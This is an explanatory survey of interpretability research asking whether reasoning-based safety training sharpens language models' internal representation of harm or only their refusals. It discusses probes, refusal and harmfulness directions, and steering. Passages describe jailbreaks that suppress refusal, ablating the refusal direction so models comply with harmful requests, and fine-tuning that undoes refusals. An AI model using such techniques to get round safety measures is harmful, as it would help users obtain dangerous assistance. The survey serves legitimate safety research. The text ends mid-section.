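# Does reasoning-based safety training change how language models represent harm, or only how they respond?

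## The question and the tools used to answer it

Reasoning-based safety training teaches a language model to reason in writing about whether a request is safe before it answers or refuses. This training comes late in a model's development. Developers first train a *base model*, a neural network that has learned only to predict text. They then train it to follow requests, usually including examples of refusing harmful ones, which makes it an *instruction-tuned model*. A *reasoning model* is trained further to write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning text, before its final answer. When some of that reasoning concerns safety, the model's refusals change, often for the better. It is less clear whether the network also represents harm differently, or only responds in a new way to the same internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

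In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for instructions on how to rob a bank. It answered, "I can't fulfill that request." Training on plain refusals uses examples that pair a harmful request with a short refusal like this one. Reasoning-based training puts some reasoning between the two, such as that robbing a bank is a violent crime and a plan would help someone commit it. Suppose two models are trained from the same base model, one with each method, and both decline the request. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, built such pairs of models from three base models and reported that the two kinds of training lead models to refuse through different computations.

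The difference could take several forms. The robbery request may be further from an innocent question about banks in the second model than in the first. Or the distance between the two requests may be the same in both models, but the second model uses that distance better. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how understanding harm relates to refusing it in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In their online summary of the same title, they left open whether safety training mostly teaches surface habits of refusing and accepting or a deeper understanding of harm.

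### How a model learns to reason about safety

The best-known method is *deliberative alignment*, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024 and used on the company's o-series reasoning models, including o1. It starts with a model that has been trained to reason and be helpful but has not yet seen any safety data. The developers collect prompts sorted by safety category. For each prompt, they insert the written policy for its category into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer. A separate reward model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.

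Then they delete the policy from the system prompt and train the model on the remaining request, chain of thought and answer. This is ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the example text. But the reasoning in the examples refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so to reproduce it the model has to store the rules in its weights and recall the right one for each request. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own reasoning and answers, the reward model scores them against the policy, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

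In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model rates them using written principles. OpenAI points out that these older methods use the safety rules only to produce training labels, so the model being trained has to infer the rules from examples.

*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) puts the usual reinforcement stage into a formula. If x is the request, z the chain of thought and y the final answer, training maximises the average of a reward

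r(x, y)

over requests x and over the pairs z and y that the model generates. The chain of thought does not appear in the reward. Training favours whatever reasoning tends to end in an acceptable answer, and neither this stage nor the supervised one contains a term that pushes harmful and harmless requests apart inside the network. If they do move apart, that is a by-product. One can argue for expecting it, since a model that must recall the right rule needs to tell categories of request apart. One can also argue against it, since a model that already tells them apart well enough could leave that part of itself alone and learn only what to write.

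A chain of thought from o1 shows why we cannot decide between these arguments from its behaviour. A user had disguised a request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, and had told the model not to print the decoded message. The request was for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic site, so that the police could not find the user. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, compared it with the rules on illicit behaviour, and wrote that the user was trying to trick it. It then refused. The harm became explicit only in text that o1 wrote after the request. A model without a chain of thought would have had to do all of this inside its layers, before the first word of its reply.

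Researchers outside OpenAI have rebuilt the method with public models. *STAR-1* (2025), an open dataset of safety reasoning, uses eight safety categories, each with a written policy. GPT-4o sorted the requests into categories, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then received about 41,000 requests, each with its category and policy. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used the same collection to pass safety reasoning from larger reasoning models to small instruction-tuned ones. The small models kept some of their old unsafe behaviour.

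These rebuilt versions make it harder to isolate the effect of safety reasoning. OpenAI's model could already reason when its safety training began. In Pathmanathan and Huang's setting, the student is not a reasoning model, so it learns to write a chain of thought and to reason about safety at the same time. Comparing the student before and after training therefore measures the combined effect of both. To separate them, a study needs a control model trained on the same requests and answers without the reasoning, or one trained to reason about something else.

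General reasoning training is easy to confuse with safety reasoning training because both produce a model that thinks before it answers. The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models are the usual example of general reasoning training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek made them by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, and that it has documented no safety-specific training for them. They may still have picked up some safety habits from that output, because R1 itself went through a reinforcement learning stage with a safety reward model, built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI, by contrast, did use deliberative alignment to train its open model GPT-OSS-20B. Findings about the R1 distilled models are therefore evidence about reasoning in general and apply to safety reasoning only by analogy.

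### Reading and changing the network's vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind all of these models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, at each token's position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds to it twice:

x ← x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately.

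The vector at the end of a request depends only on the model's weights and the text up to that point, so a chain of thought written afterwards cannot change it. If the vectors for harmful and harmless requests are further apart at that point in a model that has learned safety reasoning, the change came from training rather than from the model's reasoning about the particular request.

Most studies read the residual stream at two places. The *request's last token* is the final token of the user's text. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow that text and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The *template's last token* is the last of these, a line break in Llama-3.1, and the model computes the first token of its response from the vector there. Zhao and colleagues looked at these formatting tokens because removing them can make a model stop refusing a prompt. They found that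 harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, the first readable at the request's last token and the second at the template's last token.

A *direction* here is a line through the space of possible vectors along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this subtraction at the formatting tokens and obtained a *refusal direction* in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Applying it at the request's last token gives the *harmfulness direction*.

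A closely related tool, the *linear probe*, is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe at both positions in every layer, using 432 requests of each kind, and tested it on another 288 of each. Two numbers summarise how well a probe does. *AUROC* is the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *separation*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Because d′ is a ratio, it does not rise when a model's vectors merely grow longer.

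Researchers can compare two versions of a model with a *frozen probe*, which they fit on the first version and apply unchanged to the second, or a *refit probe*, which they train anew on each version. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a large gap between the two in Google's Gemma-3. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a frozen probe from the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-tuned version, while a probe refit on that version caught 75.1%. Instruction tuning had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 73 degrees, but the information was still there. With the frozen probe alone, much of the distinction would have seemed to be gone, and researchers using only the refit probe would have missed the rotation. The refit probe is the fairer test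 of whether training makes harmful and harmless requests more distinct, but it should be reported alongside the frozen probe, which shows whether the original direction still separates them.

The result also depends on which tokens a study reads. Llorente-Saguer derived a harmfulness direction from the same layer of the same chat models in two ways, once from the last token and once from the largest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens. The two directions were, again, about 73 degrees apart, though each separated harmful from harmless requests well. There may be no single harmfulness direction, and studies that read different positions may be measuring different things.

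Probes have a more basic limit. They show that information is *decodable*, meaning that an outsider can read it from the vector, but not that the model *uses* it. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was longer than usual and got an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 at the template's last token, though length has nothing to do with harm. A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every line in one widely used set of harmful prompts ends in a full stop, while most lines in a popular harmless set do not, so punctuation alone separates the two almost perfectly unless researchers remove it.

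To test use, researchers intervene. In *activation steering* they change the residual stream while the model runs and watch what happens to its answers. One form adds a direction:

x ← x + αr

where α sets the strength of the push. Another, *directional ablation*, removes a direction. If u is the direction scaled to length one, then

x ← x − (u · x)u

leaves a vector with no component along u. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, and ablating it can make the model comply with a harmful one, which is evidence that refusal runs through that direction.

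Steering also has weaknesses. A large push may move the vector to values that no real request produces, and it can damage the model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their plainly trained Llama at strength 10, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 35.5% to zero. A refusal from a model in that condition is weak evidence of how it normally decides.

### Three places where training could act

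One possible effect is a *sharper distinction*, meaning that training moves the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests further apart by the time it has read the request, before any decision about how to reply. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, which proposes training a model to reason about each query, gives a reason to hope this might happen. It argues that plain refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts, so their representations do not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But it also describes safety reasoning as a way of drawing out knowledge the model already has, which fits the next possibility better.

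Training might instead change the *link from harm to refusal*. The model would represent the harm in the robbery request as before, but that representation would affect the decision to refuse more strongly or more selectively. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) can work by breaking this link while leaving the representation of harm intact, so repairing the link could make a model much safer without changing how it represents harm.

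The remaining possibility is that training changes only the *output step*. The harm and refusal signals stay the same, but the second model begins a paragraph about the policy where the first began an apology. This change need not be superficial in a reasoning model, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. A model that habitually starts by writing "is this allowed?" therefore processes the question again and has room to answer it.

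Each effect predicts a different pattern of measurements.

| Effect of training | d′ at the request's last token | Readout at the template's last token | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper distinction | Rises | Probably rises as well | It takes a larger push along the harmfulness direction to make a harmful request pass as harmless |
| Different link from harm to refusal | Stays the same | Changes | The same push along the harmfulness direction moves the refusal signal by a different amount |
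| Different output step | Stays the same | Stays the same | The same push moves the refusal signal as before, but the same refusal signal leads to different words |

The effects can occur together, and real results will seldom match one row exactly. The column for the template's last token is harder to interpret for reasoning models. A plain chat model starts its reply right after that token, so it must already be deciding whether to refuse. A reasoning model starts its chain of thought there instead, and as Yamaguchi and colleagues explain, it could decide to refuse before the reasoning, during it, or in the transition to the answer. A weaker refusal signal at the template's last token may therefore mean only that the model decides later. To find out, researchers have to read the vectors again during the chain of thought and just before the final answer.

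All three change the inside of the network. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action, here its next token. The policy is stored in the same weights as the model's representations, and a model that responds differently to the same request must compute something differently at some layer and position. The question is whether that change comes before or after the point at which the network separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

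### How a near-perfect score can hide a change

The prediction of a sharper distinction is hard to test in practice because probes on current models often have an AUROC close to 1 even before any safety reasoning is introduced. A simple calculation shows how much a score that high can miss.

Suppose that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, with the same standard deviation σ and with means d′σ apart. Draw one request from each group. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. The harmful request therefore scores higher with probability

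AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d′ = 4 this gives about 0.998, and for d′ = 6 about 0.99999. The gap between the groups has grown by half, and the AUROC has moved by roughly two thousandths. Anyone who reports it to two decimal places will print 1.00 both times and conclude that nothing happened.

At a threshold where the probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it misses nearly 5% of harmful ones if d′ = 4 and about one in 8,000 if d′ = 6.

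In real measurements too, AUROC can vary far less than other measures of separation. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless data. In the versions that lost some of their refusals, a frozen probe's d′ at the template's last token fell to a median of 38% of its original value, while its AUROC never fell below 0.981. Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a direction across 12 models and found average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, but the average share of harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms ranged from 61% to 80%.

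The size of the test set also limits how much AUROC can show. With 288 requests of each kind, there are 82,944 possible pairs, and at d′ = 6 the formula predicts that about one will be in the wrong order. Beyond that point AUROC can barely increase, while d′ can keep rising. But d′ rises whether the two groups move apart or each group only clusters more tightly around its own mean, so a careful study reports the gap and the spread separately.

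Testing probes on harder requests also helps. The harmful and harmless prompts in the standard sets differ in source and style as well as content, which inflates any probe's score. Cao and colleagues tested their probes on harmful requests from new sources and harmless requests written to look harmful, and AUROC in the original chat models dropped to between 0.67 and 0.93. These lower scores leave room to detect an improvement if a model has learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more sharply.

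## What base models already represent before safety training

To show that safety training sharpened a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, researchers need to measure how sharp that distinction was in the base model. The base model may well already distinguish a request for a bomb recipe from a request for a bread recipe, because its training text covers crimes, poisons and frauds and how people react to them.

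Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's vector at each layer of base and chat models from five families. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers and was about as high for the base models as for the chat models. They also used the logit lens to convert middle-layer vectors into the tokens they would produce. The chat models gave negative or apologetic words for harmful prompts and positive words for harmless ones, while the base models gave the same formatting words for both. On this account, a model learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in pretraining, and ordinary safety training only links that distinction to refusal.

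The weakness of this result is that the harmful prompts came from public test sets while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so a classifier could separate them by style. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B and two safety-trained versions of it, but cautions that prompts with different labels came from different datasets.

### The refusal direction in base models

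In an appendix to their study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the matching base models, which had no refusal training. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through each base model. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's vector and the matching chat model's refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Harmful prompts already scored higher than harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues inferred that safety training repurposes a direction produced by pretraining.

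In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They extracted a direction from each of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model, and a version fine-tuned from the same base on the open Tülu 3 dataset. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They then steered the instruct model with each direction in turn and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

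| Direction used on the instruct model | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the Tülu version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The Tülu and instruct models were trained separately from the same base model, yet Tülu's refusal direction steered the instruct model far better than the base model's did. Du and colleagues also ran the experiment with a truthfulness direction, taken from true and false statements. The base model's truthfulness direction steered the instruct model almost exactly as well as the instruct model's own. Post-training therefore does not change every direction this much, and the change in the refusal direction needs a separate explanation.

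The method may explain part of the poor transfer. Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth from the end in base Llama and the last in the instruct model. But transfer was also poor in Gemma-2-9B, where they used the same layer and position for both versions. Removing the base direction lowered refusals from 98% to 87%, while removing the instruct model's own direction lowered them to zero. The result for the small Qwen-1.5-0.5B is less clear. Removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the effect of removing the model's own direction, although Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer too.

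Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the difference more carefully, using OLMo-3-7B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. The cosine between the base model's direction and the instruct model's refusal direction was 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. Two unrelated directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.012, or 0.070 under a stricter baseline that allows for the uneven spread of the model's vectors. So the base model contains a weak forerunner of the refusal direction. More pretraining did not bring the two directions closer. Over 13 late checkpoints, the base direction settled into its final form, while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

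### Why both findings can hold

Arditi and colleagues projected base-model vectors onto the chat model's direction, while Du and colleagues compared that direction with the base model's own. Geometrically, the first test can succeed even when the second fails.

Let b be the difference between the average harmful and average harmless vectors in the base model, c the chat model's refusal direction scaled to length one, and θ the angle between them. Along c, the two groups' averages differ by

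c · b = |b| cos θ

With a cosine of 0.155, about 15% of the full difference shows up along c. Whether that is enough to separate the groups depends on σ, the spread of each group along c:

d′ = |b| cos θ / σ

Suppose b has length 10 and σ is 0.5. Then d′ is 3.1, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, even though the two directions are nearly at right angles. A small overlap can give a clear reading when vectors vary little along the direction being read. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's refusal direction has low variance, at least in the instruct model, where it lies in the lowest tenth of the residual stream by variance.

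The same arithmetic accounts for the failed steering. Removing the base direction from a chat model takes away only the part of c that lies along b. At a cosine of 0.155, what remains of c has length

√(1 − 0.155²) ≈ 0.988

so nearly 99% of the refusal direction survives, and one would expect the model to go on refusing.

The low cosine is less surprising given that the subtraction measures different things in the two models. In a chat model, the difference at the end of the template largely reflects the decision to refuse. A base model refuses much less often, and the difference of its averages contains everything that distinguishes the two prompt sets, including topic and phrasing as well as harm. A low cosine between the two directions is evidence that refusal training built something new at that position, but not that the base model lacked a representation of harm.

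Some base models also refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model increased refusals, and ablating the refusal direction nearly eliminated them. Pretraining had therefore taught these models some of the link between harm and refusal, as well as the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

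One explanation is that the pretraining text contained ChatGPT's answers. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the requests too, but often by claiming not to understand them or not to be able to help, and ablation did not stop these refusals. Readers of the study added that Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining for the next generation, Qwen2, and may have done so earlier. A model labeled "base" may therefore have seen many refusals. OLMo's base model seems to have had less of this exposure. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that it rarely refused and that removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect, whereas the model had a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning.

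Pretraining data also affects how clearly a model represents harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on different proportions of toxic text. They found that models trained on more of it had a cleaner linear representation of toxicity, less entangled with other features. So there is no standard baseline for all models, and a study of safety reasoning has to measure the base model it starts from.

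### Harm directions from the first training step

Maruyama and Pace, in a technical report on the forum LessWrong, tracked harm directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished instruct model. They used about 1,000 prompts from each of seven categories of harm, along with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint they computed a direction for each category and one for harm in general.

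The seven directions never merged. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, discrimination was further away, and privacy violations were furthest. This arrangement formed within the first few thousand steps and held until supervised fine-tuning, which moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the rest. A single "harmfulness direction" is therefore an average over kinds of harm, and training could sharpen the model's representation of one kind without sharpening the others.

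Supervised fine-tuning also rotated the harm directions more than any other step between checkpoints, and later stages did not rotate them further. Reblitz-Richardson measured a similar rotation of about 40 degrees in OLMo-3's directions for moral content. Over pretraining, the vectors for harmful prompts moved closer to one another, and those for harmless prompts did so equally. Maruyama and Pace note that this tighter clustering alone can improve the separation between the two groups.

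More surprisingly, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher on held-out prompts from the same sources at the earliest checkpoints, even close to the random weights from which training starts. A network at that stage has not learned what fraud is. Maruyama and Pace attribute the scores to the probe exploiting telling words. Random weights still give each word its own vector and mix earlier words into later positions, so a prompt that contains "gun" has a different representation from one that does not, and a linear classifier can use that difference.

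### Telling words apart from harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* how much of a probe's accuracy surface features can explain. They compared probes on instruction-tuned models with naive Bayes, a method that only counts words and short phrases. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

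Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked harm should have classified the new prompts as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy in the models tested rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had learned a good deal about how people phrase the requests in harmful test sets. The probes were also sensitive to vocabulary, and classified as harmful 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

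The models may still represent harm well. Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models have this knowledge and the probes miss it. But the prompts came from the ordinary datasets, where word counts also separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so the result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to.

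Maruyama and Pace used similar controls across OLMo's training. They first had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but for violence and privacy it stayed near 1.0 even with random weights, so some surface cue had survived the rewriting. They then tested the directions on Wang and colleagues' pairs, which match harmful originals with harmless replacements of the same structure. The untrained network scored near chance on these pairs (roughly 0.5 to 0.7, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace), and the score rose fairly steadily through pretraining. When the harmless versions were worded differently from the harmful ones, early scores were high again.

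That climb is the best evidence in these studies that pretraining teaches a model something relevant to harm, but it is unclear how much. In a pair such as bomb and bread, the dangerous word still appears in only one of the prompts, so a model could pass by learning that bombs, poisons and guns belong together, without representing what the user intends to do.

As a further control, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels at random 20 times and fitted new directions. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the expected 0.5, but at late checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below that by chance, so a single good score can easily mislead.

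Steering is a harder test to pass because a direction that tracks only incidental features of the prompts should not affect refusal consistently. Maruyama and Pace added directions from different checkpoints to the finished instruct model, which refused 31% of a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts without steering. The earliest directions produced gibberish or had no reliable effect. From about step 100,000, directions from pretraining had small but predictable effects on the refusal rate. Directions from after supervised fine-tuning had much stronger effects, and even slight steering towards harm raised refusals sharply. Steering away from harm lowered them only a little, which suggests that refusal depends on more than the harm signal.

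Maruyama and Pace take the stronger effect as a sign that safety training makes the model more sensitive to harm. Their experiment cannot establish this because they steered only the finished model, using directions from different stages of training. The later directions may work better simply because they match the finished model's vectors, or because they contain more of its refusal direction.

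### What a base-model probe can establish

If a probe succeeds on a base model, the model already represented some difference between the two prompt sets before safety training. A high AUROC in a safety-trained model therefore doesn't show by itself that the training created that difference, though it is often read that way. The information also carries over between versions. When Llorente-Saguer applied directions fitted on base, instruct and refusal-ablated models to one another, AUROC was at least 0.90 in every pair tested. The score alone cannot show whether the probe detects harm, dangerous vocabulary or the style of a dataset.

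The choice of layer can also bias the comparison. Maruyama and Pace picked the layer with the highest AUROC in the instruct model and used it for every checkpoint, which may understate what the base model represents at other layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the layer where each of seven base models best separates moral categories. All seven separated every category, though the threshold was low (AUROC above 0.55). Post-training changed the separation differently across model families.

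One comparison by Wang and colleagues bears directly on whether training sharpens the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. They trained probes on base and instruct versions of three models and tested them on harmful prompts from a new dataset. Accuracy fell from about 99% to between 33% and 47% for both kinds of model. They describe the instruct models as slightly better, but in their figures the instruct version scored one point higher than the base version for Gemma, five points lower for Llama and two points lower for Qwen. These results show no sign that ordinary instruction tuning sharpened the distinction. However, the test is crude because it only counts how many prompts fall on the right side of a fixed threshold. A uniform shift in the scores could greatly reduce accuracy even if harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

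Harmless prompts with alarming words are a partial remedy, but they need harmful counterparts written in the same way. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compared 250 safe XSTest prompts with harmful prompts from elsewhere and got an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models, including the base models, so this comparison could not show any later improvement.

A better test would use pairs such as "How do I open my car without the key?" and "How do I open my neighbour's car without the key?" The wording is almost the same and neither prompt contains a telltale word, so a probe has to distinguish them by whose car it is and what that implies. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to biology, with 47 sets of three prompts that keep the framing of the task constant and vary only the level of risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use. The prompts were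 written to compare how often models refuse, but the same design would suit probes. If a probe scored 0.7 on such prompts with a base model and 0.9 with the same model after safety training, and was refit each time, the gain would be hard to attribute to vocabulary or the source of the prompts.

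## Separate internal signals for harm and for refusal

Safety training can change the link from harm to refusal only if a model represents the two separately. If one signal represented both harm and refusal, a model that learned to refuse more reliably would also seem to represent harm more sharply. Standard test prompts cannot show whether the signals are separate, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups might track harm, refusal or a mixture.

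Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the requests that instruction-tuned models get wrong. They sorted requests without jailbreak wording by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed the other. Then they checked, layer by layer, which cluster the requests it got wrong were closer to.

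At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted lay closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the template's last token, these mistakes grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so an accepted harmful request looked like an accepted harmless one. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the request's last token.

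The wrongly refused requests are also some evidence that the representation tracks more than alarming words. Many of them contain such words, so if it tracked nothing else, it would have grouped them with the harmful requests.

But the clustering has another possible explanation, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The template's last token might encode harm too, and the model might have accepted these particular requests because it had misclassified them as harmless by that point. To test this, they had to change the signals and see how that affected the answers.

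### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues first added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests. Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 began to refuse them, as they did when pushed along the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had the same effect even though they are nearly at right angles (the reported cosine is about 0.1). The harmfulness direction might make the model represent the request as harmful, which then leads to a refusal, while the refusal direction produces the refusal directly. Or both might simply push the model towards an apology.

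To tell the harm signal from the refusal signal, the researchers needed a task in which a model that detects harm should answer yes. One prompt states that a user wants to make a cake and asks whether this could cause harm, and another asks the same about a bomb. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
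|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse an ordinary request, but when the question is whether the cake request is harmful, the same push makes it answer "Certainly". The direction therefore changes how the model answers the question about harm, and doesn't just push it towards words of refusal.

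The refusal column is harder to interpret. The answer for the cake was already "No", so the push may have done nothing there. It does affect this task, though, because it changes the answer for the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, that answer would mean that the refusal direction had made a bomb seem harmless, which would be an odd effect. A simpler reading is that it makes words like "No" more likely whatever the question is.

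On the forum where the researchers posted their summary, a reader called jamies objected to calling this refusal, because a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produces "No" here, jamies argued, it has failed to cause a refusal, and perhaps it doesn't control refusal at all. Zhao replied that the name only describes the direction's effect, which is to bring out words that mean refusal in a given context. That may be shallower than a decision to decline, and Zhao thought it worth studying whether models have a general concept of declining. If the prompt did not prescribe the two answers, Zhao expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

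This exchange barely weakens the case for a separate harm signal, because the "Certainly" for the cake does not depend on what "No" means. But it limits what researchers can infer from the refusal direction. If that direction mainly makes certain opening words more likely, that is another reason why a weaker refusal signal in a reasoning model may not mean fewer refusals.

Later attempts to reproduce the steering had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed 23% at first. In a rerun that controlled the steering strength and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones, it reversed none and moved the answers towards "safe".

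Reblitz-Richardson also ran the reverse test, removing the refusal direction and checking whether models could still judge moral scenarios. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero while accuracy on the moral judgments hardly changed (73% and 75%). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So judgment can be separated cleanly from refusal in OLMo but only partly in Llama. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* describes a similar partial separation in Qwen3-1.7B, where the subspaces for harm, refusal and instructions contain some shared and some separate information.

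### Harm signals under jailbreaks and retraining

If the signals are separate, an attack or a round of training could change one but not the other. Zhao and colleagues scored each prompt for harm and for refusal by how close it was to the reference clusters at the two positions. Jailbreak prompts had low refusal scores overall, but some types still had high harm scores. Those jailbreaks seem to suppress refusal without making the request look harmless to the model.

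Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by its harm cluster, regardless of what the model is about to do. If it classifies the request as harmful, the system can cut off the model's response. On jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in persuasive arguments, they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on these prompts, because all of them are harmful. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, so it was not simply flagging everything. It missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, which suggests that persuasion sometimes weakens the harm signal as well.

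Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse of safety training. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harm signal hardly changed. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened refusals. Training can therefore reverse a model's behaviour with very little change to its harm signal, so a large improvement in refusals after reasoning-based safety training is weak evidence that the model now represents harm more sharply.

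On their project page, Zhao and colleagues write that the fine-tuning barely affected the refusal reading either. This is more surprising and, if it holds, means the fine-tuning must have acted mostly on the output step. To remedy the separation of the two signals, *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that couples them.

### Recognition and execution

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, isolated the two signals by switching off part of the network. Each attention step consists of many parallel units called heads. Wu and colleagues used an existing algorithm to find the heads that refusal depends on, and ran harmful and harmless prompts with those heads on and off. With the heads off, any remaining difference between the prompts should come from their content, so they trained a probe on that difference to get a *recognition axis*:

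recognition ≈ harmful(off) − harmless(off)

For the *execution axis* they looked at what the heads add to each kind of prompt:

execution ≈ [harmful(on) − harmful(off)] − [harmless(on) − harmless(off)]

The second bracket takes out whatever the heads add to every prompt, which should leave only the refusal signal.

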